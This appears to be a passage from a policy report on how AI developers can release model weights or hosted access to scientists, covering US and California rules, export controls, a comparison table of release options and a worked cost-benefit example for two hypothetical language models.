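No American federal statute requires permission to publish a model's weights. Under the executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily show advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety information about models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, with no exemption for research-only weights.

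Export controls are the main uncertainty. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department based its order to Anthropic partly on a power to stop exports that might help foreign military intelligence. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote use. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's powers.

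Export controls apply more naturally to weights than to hosted access, because the file itself leaves the country. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control some model weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. Export rules exempt software and technology that someone has made public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". A fully open model fits that description, but a research-only model arguably doesn't if its licence forbids sharing, as AlphaFold 3's does outside the user's organisation.

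Restricting a model to approved researchers could give the government more legal control over it than publishing it openly would. This matters mostly for models with dangerous abilities. But a university should check the export rules before sharing restricted weights with a foreign laboratory, since a research purpose doesn't guarantee that the transfer is allowed.

### Choosing for two models

The table compares the options as developers usually offer them.

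| | Hosted, public | Hosted, vetted | Research-only weights | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to internals | None or very little | Usually none; possible under supervision | Full | Full, with data and often checkpoints |
| Replication years later | Only while the developer keeps the model running | The same | Yes, if someone keeps a copy and the licence lasts | Yes, and people can retrace the training |
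| Monitoring | Prompts and replies | The same, linked to a verified user | Almost none after download | None |
| Withdrawal | Immediate | Immediate | Stops new downloads only | Stops new downloads only |
| Cost to a scientist | Low for occasional use; sometimes free | Low to moderate | Hardware or rental | Hardware or rental |
| Commercial use | Usually allowed, for a fee | Often allowed for internal work | Forbidden | Allowed |
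| Who decides on access | Developer, sometimes government | The same | Developer, until copies spread | Anyone can download it |

Suppose a developer has two language models and is deciding whether to give scientists the weights or only hosted access. Model A is worse than existing open-weight models in every respect. Model B is better than any of them at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Giving out the weights is worthwhile if the extra benefit to science over hosted access exceeds the chance of a leak multiplied by the harm it would do. Only marginal risk counts as harm here. The numbers below are invented, on a scale where that extra benefit is 20.

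| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra benefit to science | 20 | 20 |
| Harm if the weights leak | 5 | 1,000 |
| Highest acceptable chance of a leak | 100% | 2% |

For Model A, the weights are worth releasing even if a leak is certain. The developer therefore has no safety reason to screen applicants, and a research-only licence would mainly keep out start-ups, hospitals and company scientists. A fully open release is the best choice if the developer can afford it and has the right to publish the data. If the developer needs income from hosting, a clause like Mistral's would protect that income while leaving most other businesses free to use the model.

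Model B is a poor candidate for the usual kind of research-only release. If each person with a copy has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the developer can give it to at most 20 people, perhaps two laboratories of ten, while keeping the overall chance of a leak below 2%.

The developer should host Model B instead. Software companies and independent maintainers could apply for full access to find and fix flaws, and the public could use a version that blocks dangerous security work. A few outside scientists could study the internals under supervision. Hosting wouldn't remove the risk, because people can open fraudulent accounts or get round safeguards, but the developer could respond when it noticed them doing so.

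The answer for Model B should change over time. If open-weight models catch up in about four months, as Mozilla's ranking suggests they might, the harm from releasing B's weights will fall towards the figure for Model A. The developer should then repeat the comparison, testing a version of B with its safeguards removed, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. Until it releases the weights, it could promise to keep the exact version that scientists tested available for a fixed period, such as five years, so that others could repeat their work.
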